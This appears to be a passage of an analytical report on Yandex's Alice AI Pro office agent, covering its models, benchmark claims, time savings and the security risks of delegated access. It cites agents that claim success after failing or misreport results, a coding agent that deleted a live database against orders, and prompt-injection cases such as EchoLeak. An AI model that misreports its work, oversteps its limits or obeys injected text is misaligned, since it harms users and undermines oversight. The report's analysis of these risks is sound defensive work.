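Users can probably choose from the more than 30 models in AI Studio, since Yandex sells the agent there. Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio* lists three of Yandex's own models (Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT 5.1 Pro and YandexGPT 5 Lite) as well as DeepSeek's. Some models may not suit an agent, which needs a model that can write tool calls. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, an entry in an independent directory, shows this ability for only one of the two Alice AI models it covers, though the entry may be incomplete.

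AI Studio added DeepSeek-V3.2 in March for reasoning agents. It is an open model, meaning that DeepSeek publishes its parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) and anyone with suitable computers can run it. Yandex runs it in Russia, so customers' documents don't go to China. According to CNews, large customers can also connect over a private line without any logging of their requests.

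### Alice AI LLM Flash and the 56% figure

In May 2026 Yandex released Alice AI LLM Flash, a fast model for working with texts and documents. Such work makes up about 60% of business requests to Yandex's models. Yandex compared Flash with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and Flash did better in 56% of business tasks, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT*. The figure was 73% for dialogues, 66% for summarising and structuring text, and 61% for finding data in files and knowledge bases. The article doesn't say how many answers Yandex compared or who judged them.

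Such figures normally come from side-by-side tests. Both models get the same request, and a person or another language model picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. The preference rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. It doesn't measure how often the model's answers are right. A model can win 56% of the time whether both models' answers are usually good or usually bad.

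The treatment of ties can change the result a great deal. Suppose Flash wins 30 comparisons in a hundred, loses 18 and ties 52. If a tie counts as half a win, the rate is 56%. Without the ties it is 62.5%, and if only outright wins count it is 30%. The number of comparisons matters too. For a preference rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons without ties, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

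With 100 comparisons, a result of 56% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 46% to 66%, so Flash might not be better. With 1,000, the range is 53% to 59%.

The overall figure is also lower than all three specific ones. If all four figures come from the same test, Flash must have done worse on the remaining tasks. For example, if dialogues, summaries and data retrieval made up half of the test in equal parts, Flash would have won about 45% of the other half. www1.ru doesn't say what the remaining tasks were.

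The main weakness of a preference rate for agents is that the judge usually sees only the text of the answer. In the laptop purchase, two models might both clearly recommend Beta, one after checking all three suppliers and the other without checking. A judge could easily prefer the second answer if it is shorter. The judge also wouldn't notice that a model had sent the same email twice. To catch such errors, a tester has to let the model use the tools and then inspect the mailbox or database.

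GPT-5.4 mini was also a modest baseline. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* presents the full-size model as the one for professional work with spreadsheets, documents and other software. Comparing two small, fast models is reasonable, but beating GPT-5.4 mini doesn't show that Flash is as good as GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

### Alice AI Foundation LLM

Yandex has published far more about Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it released in September 2026 under a licence that allows free commercial use. This model probably doesn't run the agent. Yandex calls it an experimental version for testing design choices and says a future reasoning model will provide Alice AI's agent abilities, according to CNews. It is also a base model, which has learned from text but needs further training before it reliably follows instructions. Its results are mainly useful as a sign of what Yandex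 can build.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina, Volotova and colleagues, 2026) describes how Yandex trained the model in about six months. The main stage used 17.5 trillion tokens. Three shorter stages, two for longer texts and one for reasoning and agent work, added 570 billion, bringing the total to about 18 trillion, the figure in press reports.

The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Each of its 48 layers contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token. The ten experts with the highest scores process the token, together with one shared expert that processes every token. The next token may go to a different ten. The router learns during training which experts to use, and they don't correspond to subjects such as law or accounting.

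One summary in CNews gives the number of active parameters as 80 billion, then as 3 billion in the next sentence. The correct figure is 3 billion. In the model's full name, "80B" is the total number of parameters and "A3B" is the number of active ones.

### What this means for a customer's own server

A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. For this one, that is about 6 billion operations, against 160 billion if all 80 billion parameters were active. Take the thirty contracts from the sub-agent example, 240,000 tokens in all. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would read them in about 14 seconds, while a model of the same size without experts would need over six minutes. (The estimate leaves out the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other.)

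The server still has to keep all 80 billion parameters in memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. At the usual 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, they take up 160 gigabytes. That would fill two 80-gigabyte accelerator cards, and the text being processed also needs space, so a company would want at least three. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits each usually reduces quality somewhat, but it brings them down to 40 gigabytes, which fits on one card.

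Other models need much more. Alice AI LLM, Yandex's closed model from October 2025, has about three times as many parameters. GigaChat 3.5, an open model from the Russian bank Sber, has 432 billion parameters, according to ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5*. The last two columns of the table below are estimates by the same method.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory at 16 bits | Operations per token |
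|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice AI Foundation LLM | 80 billion | 3 billion | 160 GB | 6 billion |
| Alice AI LLM | 235 billion | 22 billion | 470 GB | 44 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 568 GB | 26 billion |
| GigaChat 3.5 | 432 billion | 28 billion | 864 GB | 56 billion |

A server with eight 80-gigabyte cards could hold any of these except GigaChat 3.5. For a bank waiting for the on-premises version of Alice AI Pro, the hardware it has to buy will therefore depend largely on the choice of model.

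Yandex's design also saves memory on long tasks, which suits an agent because its context keeps growing. Only 12 of the model's 48 layers store more data with each token, whereas in most models every layer does. The other 36 keep a summary of fixed size.

### How well do Yandex's models use tools?

The Foundation model is strong on facts about Russia. On HardMultiQA, a set of difficult questions that Yandex based on requests to Alice AI, it scored 67.9%, against 65.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On Russian law it scored 49.6% against DeepSeek's 40.5%, though about half its answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions in English, it scored 79.0%, below DeepSeek's 89.4%. Yandex wrote the Russian tests itself, but it has published HardMultiQA so that others can repeat the comparison.

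When an agent searches a company's files, it often retrieves irrelevant passages, and Yandex tested how such text affects its model. An earlier version of the model scored 30 to 40% lower when given documents that didn't contain the answer than when given no documents. After Yandex trained it on examples with irrelevant text, the drop was 10%.

Skill at hard reasoning problems carried over to agent work less than one might expect. Yandex first trained a version on difficult reasoning tasks without examples of tool use, and it did substantially worse than a comparable model from the Chinese company Alibaba on most agent tests. Yandex then added records of agents at work, including about 7 billion tokens from artificial databases where an agent had to find, create, change and delete entries, as office agents do in a customer database. This closed much of the gap.

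Lialikova and colleagues also tested the finished model on agent tasks after a round of training on agent examples:

| Test | Task | Success on the first attempt | Success in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Write correct tool calls | 69.2% | Not given |
| τ²-bench | Help a simulated customer by using a company's tools | 73.8% | 94.9% |
| VitaBench | Carry out requests across everyday services | 23.6% | 52.0% |
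| DeepPlanning, shopping | Plan purchases within set limits | 29.2% | Not given |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | 54.2% | Not given |

The first-attempt column matters most for office work, because an agent can't take back a contract it has already emailed. On VitaBench the model failed more than three-quarters of the time. Yandex found that reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, raises these scores.

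Yandex published one direct comparison with stronger models. It used 600 database tasks from Agent World Model, the outside project that had inspired Yandex's artificial databases. Yandex kept these tasks out of its training data and scored each model on how well it completed them, on average. An early version of the Foundation model got 48.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking got 77.8%, and GLM-5, an open Chinese model, came first with 80.1%. Yandex warns that some of the tasks were faulty, but faulty tasks alone can't explain a gap of about 30 points. The finished model would presumably do better.

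The comparison also makes Yandex's model look stronger than it would against the leading models, because GPT-5.2 was well behind them by December 2026. Its successor, GPT-5.4, had already set a record on the telecom part of τ²-bench, according to *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price*. Yandex gives a single τ²-bench score without a separate telecom result, so the two scores can't be compared directly. Still, on this evidence, the Foundation model is efficient for its size but some way behind the best models at using tools. Alice AI Pro may do considerably better if the customer picks a stronger model.

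### The reliance on Chinese models

GLM-5, the best model on the Agent World Model tasks, is Chinese. Dependence on Chinese models is enough of an issue in Russia that Vedomosti mentioned it in the subtitle of an interview with Grigory Atrepyev of Yandex Cloud.

Yandex uses these models openly. It offers customers DeepSeek-V3.2, saying this is often easier, cheaper and safer than setting up their own servers for the model, and it also uses the model in its own programming assistant. Companies that want to avoid Chinese models may not realize that Alice AI LLM is derived from one. Yandex built it by continuing to train Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on several trillion more tokens.

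Building on a Chinese model makes practical sense. Yandex got a large model without paying to train one from scratch, and nobody in China can switch off a copy running on a server in Moscow. For customers worried about leaks, the server's location matters more than the model's country of origin.

One argument against relying on Chinese models is that their makers could stop publishing the best ones. Yandex could keep the old models but would soon fall behind. GLM-5, for example, scored 13 points higher than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, on the same database tasks. A model may also have hidden flaws or political slants from its original training, which are hard to find by examining its billions of parameters. Foreign models can also be weak on Russian subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, which has as many active parameters as the Foundation model, scored only 27.9% on Russian law. This is the easiest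 of the three problems to fix, since more training on Russian texts helps and an agent can look up the law.

The Foundation model is meant to address the first two concerns. Yandex trained it from random initial parameters, so it inherits none from other models. Some Russian coverage made broader claims. CNews called the model "sovereign AI" in a headline, and Vedomosti reported that Yandex had used no foreign components. Darth Sahara (2026) wrote more accurately, in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, that Yandex used no parameters from external open models.

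Much of the design is Chinese. Yandex started with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. LLM Stats' *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Base* lists the same specifications as Yandex's model: 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and 512 experts, with ten chosen and one shared. Yandex then replaced parts of the architecture with methods from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and the team behind the Kimi models. The training software used CUDA, from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Borrowing published methods is normal in the field and doesn't mean Yandex needs anyone's permission to run the model. Its dependence on chips is more serious, because it would need more of them to train a successor.

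## Can it really do 30 to 50% of office tasks?

Yandex published no test results alongside this figure in July. Tests of other companies' agents in late 2026 suggest that the best ones finish about half of well-defined business tasks correctly without help, so 30 to 50% of tasks is believable for some offices. The time saved would be much smaller than the claim implies, because employees have to explain each task, check the result and redo whatever the agent got wrong.

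### Two readings of one sentence

In July, CNews reported that the agent could do "30 to 50% of the tasks of office employees", "which take up to a third of working time". The word "which" is ambiguous in both Russian and English. It may refer to the tasks the agent can do, which would then take up to 13.3 hours of a 40-hour week. Or it may refer to a larger group of tasks, of which the agent can do 30 to 50%. If that group takes 13.3 hours, the agent's part takes 4 to 6.7 hours.

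The grammar supports the wide reading, 13.3 hours, because all of an office employee's tasks fill the whole week, not a third of it. The CNews headline supports the narrow reading, 4 to 6.7 hours, because it refers to up to half of *routine* tasks, and routine tasks could easily take a third of the week.

On the wide reading, the agent would mostly do short tasks. If it can do half of an employee's tasks, and these take up a third of their working time, they take half as long on average as the rest.

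Yandex had already claimed a time saving for an earlier assistant, Alice Pro. According to CIPR's *Yandex*, the company's entry on the website of a Russian technology fair, Alice Pro frees up to 20% of staff working time, or 8 hours a week. The wide reading gives a saving two-thirds larger than that, while the narrow reading gives a smaller one, 10 to 17% of the week. Yandex is unlikely to have announced a more capable product that saves less time, so it probably meant the wide reading, unless the two figures were calculated on different bases. Like the July announcement, the entry gives no method for its figure.

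### Checking and redoing the work

Both readings give the time that the tasks take now. The agent also creates some work, which has to come off the saving. Suppose the tasks take *T* hours a week, the agent does a share *p* of them acceptably, and the employee redoes the rest from scratch. Explaining the tasks and checking the results takes a share *c* of the original time. Then:

hours saved per week = *T* × (*p* − *c*)

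The table uses illustrative success rates and sets *c* at 20%.

| Tasks done acceptably | Hours saved, wide reading | Hours saved, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, with no checking | 13.3 | 4 to 6.7 |
| 90% | 9.3 | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| 60% | 5.3 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| 40% | 2.7 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

An agent that got only one task in five right would save the employee no time at these rates, and a less accurate one would make the work take longer.

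The share *c* varies a lot from task to task. Adding an item to a task tracker takes about a minute by hand. If typing the request and glancing at the result takes 30 seconds, *c* is 50%, and the agent must be right more than half the time just to break even. Looking for renewal clauses in thirty contracts is a much better job for an agent, since a lawyer can check the clauses it quotes far faster than he or she could read the contracts. (This wouldn't reveal a clause that the agent had missed.)

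The formula underrates the agent by assuming that an employee redoes every failed task from scratch, when correcting one wrong figure in a good draft is quicker. It also assumes that the employee notices every failure, which overrates the agent.

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, tested how human feedback affects AI agents' performance on fairly simple jobs it had selected. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, feedback helped agents complete more jobs but took substantially more time, and the agents still didn't succeed reliably across all the jobs.

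### How errors add up over many steps

A task with several steps can go wrong at any of them. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *q*ⁿ. A ten-step task would succeed about 60% of the time if each step had a 95% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each had a 99% chance. In the laptop purchase described earlier, the agent carried out 12 of the 14 steps. It would get all 12 right about 54% of the time at 95% per step, and about 89% of the time at 99%.

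These figures are too low if the agent can catch its mistakes. Suppose the software detects 80% of failed steps and lets the model try once more, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and all ten succeed about 89% of the time. Retrying works well when an application returns an error message, such as when the agent leaves a digit out of a tax number. It does not help when the agent enters a wrong but plausible payment term, and it cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

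The formula also fails when errors come in clusters. If one purchase in twenty relies on an outdated price list that spoils every step, and the other nineteen go perfectly, then each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole purchase.

Yandex's own results contain clusters of this kind. Its Foundation model completed 73.8% of the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench on the first attempt. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved 99.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but it solved 94.9%. It failed all four attempts about eleven times as often as independent failures would imply, so it probably could not do some of the tasks, and retrying those further would have increased the cost without solving them.

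### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Success rates for real office work come from tests of other systems, mostly agents that run on the leading American models. Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, tests models on jobs its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Even the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI ability fell short, so a high general ranking does not guarantee acceptable office work.

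Epoch had run a similar test in October, with 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to an AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They consider that a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it.

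The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. An office agent could similarly report a fall in quarterly spending because it had failed to open some of the invoices.

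Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and designing experiments has little in common with bookkeeping. The selection is also biased against the models, because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The averages therefore exclude work that an agent could already do, and they don't show what share of all Epoch's tasks such work makes up.

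### Business workflows

AutomationBench tests work closer to what Yandex has in mind. Zapier, which sells software for linking business applications, built it from workflows that run across several applications. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every check, so one email to the wrong address can make it fail. Zapier runs the official test on private tasks, so developers can't train their models on the answers.

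In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If an office agent matched Gemini's score and *c* was 20%, it would save about 4.5 hours a week on the wide reading and 1.4 to 2.3 hours on the narrow one. Saving 4.5 hours would free about 11% of the week, roughly half of what Yandex advertised for Alice Pro.

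Many agents also report success when they have failed. Zapier found that one of Anthropic's Opus models did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. GPT-5.4 is an older model, and newer ones may report their results more accurately. If an agent fails at 50 of 100 tasks but reports success on 40 of those failures, the employee receives 90 reports of success and has to check them all to find the 40 false ones.

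### Getting it right every time

A daily report is only useful if it is right every day. ShellBench, another recent test, measures this kind of consistency by running each task three times under identical conditions. The tasks are personal errands, but like office work, they involve emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and out-of-date information. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

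OpenAI has reported a better result for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. One task was to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. If every question were equally hard, this score would imply about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. More probably, the model nearly always gets some questions right and is unreliable on others. A company could still use it, provided it found out which of its own tasks the model does reliably.

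### Longer assignments

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay on Upwork, averaging 29 hours of work each. Human evaluators count a project as automated if the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% and the next best model 21.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*.

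A score of 41.3% is in the middle of Yandex's range, but the test covers different work. Its projects include logos, sound effects and 3D models of houses, and it leaves out conversations with the client. Writing reports and finding and organising data are the tasks most like office work, and they are among those agents do best. Agents have the most trouble with projects in which many files must be consistent with each other.

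GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the firm chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to matter most. When the test came out on 2 November, the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. One finance task concerns an $880 million takeover, with the relevant facts scattered across about 2,000 files.

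Few purchasing clerks do anything as difficult, so the 12% is little guide to routine work. But the search through the files is realistic, and some easier tests require much less searching. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task from GDPval, an older OpenAI test, in which an account manager prepares a price quote for a client. The model receives the client's request and the price list, and has to find only the relevant health standards, which are on the web. In a real office, it might first have to work out which of four price lists is current.

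### Evidence from real use

OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones. These estimates come from a company that sells agents and cover some of the most experienced users, and work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction.

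Records from ordinary customers would be a better guide to ordinary offices. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski et al., 2026) uses such records to study the shift from assistants that converse to agents that carry out whole tasks. To estimate the hours saved, a researcher also needs to know how long the same work takes without the agent. A company could find this out by giving the agent to a randomly chosen half of a department and comparing the two halves after a few months. The comparison should include the time people spend correcting the agent's drafts, not just how quickly it produces them.

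### How far these results apply to Alice AI Pro

None of these results comes from Alice AI Pro, which would probably score lower on the same tests. Yandex lists only its own and open-source models for AI Studio, while closed American models lead these tests. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If office work showed the same lag, an open model in November would have matched the closed models of that spring, before any model had scored as high as 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index.

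The software around the model matters too. ShellBench tested the same models in several programs that control which tools and data an agent can use. GPT-6 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 in a program called Pi, but worse in Anthropic's Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Yandex built its own software for Alice AI Pro, so customers can't be sure how well a model will do there from its results elsewhere.

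### Yandex's case

Yandex could reasonably object that these tests are harder than daily office work. Test designers look for tasks that are difficult for current models, whereas office employees spend much of their day on small, repetitive jobs such as arranging meetings and filling in standard contracts. A skill can also give the model the company's own procedure, which reduces the guesswork that leads to failures. And because the agent works in the background, it can save an employee time even when it takes longer than a person would.

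The best score on the Remote Labor Index also rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and Alice AI Pro can benefit from better models as AI Studio adds them. Even if 30 to 50% was too high in July 2026, it could be realistic a year later.

This is fair evidence that the agent can handle a third or more of some employees' tasks. It is weaker evidence that the agent can save them a third of their time, because explaining and checking use up most of the saving on the small jobs that suit it best. The results for other companies' agents fit better with what Grigory Atrepyev of Yandex Cloud told Vedomosti, which was that the agent is for now an additional tool that saves time on routine tasks. His description would still be true if the agent saved each employee only two hours a week, or 5% of working time.

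### The trial at Nornickel

The mining company Nornickel was already testing the agent at launch and helped define three uses for it, according to CNews: checking documents against drafting standards, sorting costs into categories and searching the company's internal rules.

These are sensible choices for an agent. Drafting standards are written down, so a reviewer can check each objection against the rule behind it. Costs fall into a limited number of categories, and a search result can link to the page it came from. The agent doesn't have to send or buy anything, and most of the work takes only a few steps, so errors have less room to build up. But the three uses are much narrower than the July example of a complete purchase, so success at Nornickel would not show that the agent can do half the work of a purchasing department.

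Nornickel could measure how accurately the agent categorises costs with fairly little effort. Its accountants have presumably categorised the costs of earlier years, so the company could give the agent 400 old entries and compare its answers with the accountants'. If 380 matched, the accuracy would be 95%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The launch notice doesn't report any such result, how many people took part in the trial, or whether they saved time. Yandex's later announcements about Alice, up to early December, contain no results from Nornickel either.

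## What can go wrong when it acts with an employee's rights?

The uses that Nornickel helped define require the agent only to read, check and sort. The agent Yandex described in July would also send contracts and arrange purchases in an employee's name. CNews' *Swordfish Security представила обновленный фреймворк оценки AI Security* (2026) reports a warning from Swordfish, a Russian security company, that once a model has tools and permissions, its error can become an action inside a company's systems. Yandex gave no figures on such errors at the launch, so the cases below come from other companies' assistants.

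### Delegated access and separate accounts

Under the July plan, the agent would work with the employee's rights. This is called delegated access, and it needs little setup. It also keeps a junior clerk from using the agent to open the director's files, because the systems give the agent no more access than the clerk has.

An employee's rights are usually much wider than one task needs. A clerk who wants three laptop offers compared may have access to ten years of email, every supplier contract and the whole customer database. An application can check whose rights a request carries, but not why the agent made it. Anything that misleads the agent can therefore lead it to misuse the clerk's rights. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s as the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with proper authority misuses it for someone who has none.

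Yandex chose a different design for SourceCraft, its platform for programmers, where each agent has its own account and submits its work for review, ServerNews reported. An administrator can let such an account read only one folder, or close it without locking out an employee. But someone has to set the rights for every agent. If those rights are too broad, a junior clerk can ask the agent for a file that he or she couldn't open directly.

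Separate accounts also make it easier to see who did what. When an agent changes a price under the clerk's name, the customer database may show the clerk as the author, and a year later nobody can tell whether a person or the agent entered the figure. If the agent has its own account, the database records the change as the agent's, but the company still needs to know who gave it the task.

A company can combine the two designs by giving the agent its own account and allowing only the actions open to both the agent and the employee:

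permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ employee's rights

An agent can be limited to the folders that both it and the employee may open. If the agent has access to purchasing and travel, and a clerk has access to purchasing and payroll, the agent can open only purchasing for that clerk. It isn't known whether Alice AI Pro can be limited this way. Yandex's AI Studio has some of the controls this would need. Its access manual separates the role for calling MCP servers from the role for changing them, and recommends narrow roles. These roles determine who can reach a server, but what the agent can do to a customer record in amoCRM presumably depends on the amoCRM account used for the connection.

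### Mistakes that need no attacker

If a manager asks the agent to "clear out last year's supplier offers", meaning that it should archive them, the agent might delete them instead. The system would not block the deletion, because the manager has the right to delete those files. Even a clear instruction may not prevent such a mistake. In July 2025 a programming agent from the American company Replit deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. Testing a request once helps only partly, because a generative model can give different results for the same request, as CNews noted.

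Invented facts are harder to notice. Suppose a contract template has a field for the late-payment penalty and the supplier's offer doesn't mention one. The model may fill in 0.5% a day because many contracts contain a similar penalty. The clause looks as professional as the rest of the page, and if both sides sign, the company may owe the penalty. Experienced reviewers miss such errors too. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 government report, prepared partly with an OpenAI model, that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

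Some of the agent's actions can be wrong even though the employee has the right to take them. For example, a supplier might send an invoice, then resend it with a corrected address and a new number, and the agent prepares a payment for each. The employee is entitled to pay both, the supplier is genuine and the amounts match the invoices. In the ShellBench tests, agents often made mistakes like this one. The agent can also send a permitted message to the wrong person, for instance when the address book has two people called Ivanov and it offers the discount to the wrong one.

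The agent can also show data to the wrong person using only files it is allowed to open. While it negotiates with Alpha, it may have Beta's offer in its context, and it may quote Beta's price in the email. Inside the company, the usual cause is old permissions. For example, a salary spreadsheet shared with all staff five years ago may go unnoticed until an assistant finds it in a search. Инк points out that Google and Microsoft advise business customers to put access rights in order before switching on an agent. At its September conference, Yandex introduced a tool for finding excessive rights.

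Good permissions don't help if the assistant fails to apply a restriction. In early 2026 a fault caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to summarise emails with confidentiality labels that should have prevented this. Microsoft said that nobody had seen anything they weren't already entitled to see. Even so, an employee could have pasted such a summary into a message to a customer.

### Instructions hidden in a document

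Outsiders can cause these failures on purpose. In a prompt injection, someone places text in an email, file or web page, hoping that a model will treat it as an instruction. This can work because the model receives the employee's request, the company's rules and a supplier's offer as text in one context, with no reliable way to separate the text it should follow from the text it should only read. A supplier could hide a line in its offer to get the agent to rank it first or disclose competitors' prices.

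An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads outside text, has access to private data and can send information out. The purchasing agent meets all three conditions. Yandex's official server for Yandex 360 doesn't let agents send email, but an agent could still send information out in a query to a web search or a plugin.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, another workplace assistant, has already had a flaw of this kind. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025 and called it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and leak data from them. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

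Anthropic measured the risk in August 2025 for an agent that works in a web browser. It ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case from before the safeguards, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking. Anthropic has since reported much lower rates for newer models, but an attacker can try many times at almost no cost. If each of *k* malicious emails has an independent chance *a* of success, the chance that at least one works is:

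1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

If *a* is 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred emails succeeds is 63%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and a defence that stops one email will stop close copies of it.

AI Studio offers filters against unwanted requests and answers, which combine a specially trained moderation model with dictionaries of forbidden content, according to Yandex's *Security*. These filters should catch crude attacks, but they would have much more trouble with a sentence that could appear in any business letter, such as a request to send future invoices to a new address. Customers of Alice AI Pro also choose their own model, and models differ in how well they resist injected instructions, so one test result would not apply to every customer.

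### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limits on access reduce the damage from every failure described so far. An agent that can't open the payroll folder can't leak its contents, no matter who wrote the instruction. Alexander Bochkin, the head of the Russian software company Infomaximum, told CNews that agents should have only the powers they need, and that companies should control and log how agents transfer data and change records.

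The limits don't prevent errors inside the permitted area. A purchasing agent has to read offers and prepare orders, so it can prepare a bad order. Permissions also tend to outlast the task. The ready-made Alice AI for Business asks for the user's permission before it uses another service, according to CNews, but an employee who connects a mailbox for one search may well leave it connected for months. When a website requires a login, Yandex's consumer agent, "Act!", hands the page to the user, and the login stays active for later tasks, CNews reported. For an office, access that expires when the task ends would be safer, though employees would have to grant it again each time.

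Инк suggests starting with one or two low-risk tasks, such as analysing customer enquiries or compiling reports. This is sensible and resembles what Nornickel is doing.

### Approval by a person

In July Yandex did not specify which actions were "important" enough to need approval. Grigory Atrepyev of Yandex Cloud came closest to a definition in September, when Vedomosti asked him about responsibility for an agent's mistakes. ПРАЙМ's *В andex Cloud рассказали, как ИИ-агенты снизят рутину в компаниях* (2026) quotes him as saying that an agent can collect data and propose a solution, but a person must confirm any change to information, any entry in a system and any software patch.

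Taken literally, the rule covers even one-minute jobs. Adding a task to the tracker and arranging a meeting, two of Artur Samigullin's examples from the launch, each put an entry in a system, so the employee would have to confirm them. If the agent does them without asking, Yandex applies a looser rule in practice. In "Act!", the user has to approve purchases, orders, bookings and telephone calls. A list like this, based on spending and commitments, would not be enough for an office, where an email with the wrong attachment can do more harm than a small purchase.

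The broad rule also takes up employees' time. If the agent asks an employee for 40 confirmations a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, that adds up to 20 minutes a day, or about 1.7 hours a week. On the narrow reading of Yandex's productivity claim, an agent as good as the best one on Zapier's test would save only 1.4 to 2.3 hours a week. Confirmations could therefore use up most or all of the time saved, unless the employee clicks "yes" without reading them.

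People do seem to move in this direction. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work. Watching is a reasonable way to supervise an agent on the screen, but it doesn't suit one that works in the background while the employee is in a meeting.

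Atrepyev acknowledged that anyone can overlook an error, though he wants the checkpoint to stay. Mikhail Lobotsky, acting head of the rival cloud company Cloud.ru, said in Коммерсантъ's *Cloud.ru* that people are tempted to hand over responsibility to models as they improve, and that companies have to redesign their processes to put people at the control points. His company had halved its support staff and planned to replace the first line of support with AI by the end of the year.

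Whether the employee can catch a mistake depends partly on what the confirmation window shows. "Send contract to Beta?" gives them almost nothing to check. A window with the full contract, the fields the agent filled in and the source of each figure would let them spot the invented penalty. Even then, approval comes too late for some mistakes. If a sub-agent has misreported Alpha's payment terms, the employee approves a choice that looks right. Atrepyev's rule also lets the agent gather data without confirmation, so nobody would have to approve the search that brings the salary spreadsheet into the context.

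### The record of the agent's steps

The activity record that Yandex promised in July would let a company find other contracts with the same fault and warn the people affected, though it would not prevent anything by itself. It would need to contain the employee's request, the documents the agent retrieved, every tool call with its result, and the name of whoever approved the action. The model's explanation is less reliable than such a record, because it can be plausible but have little to do with why the model made its choice.

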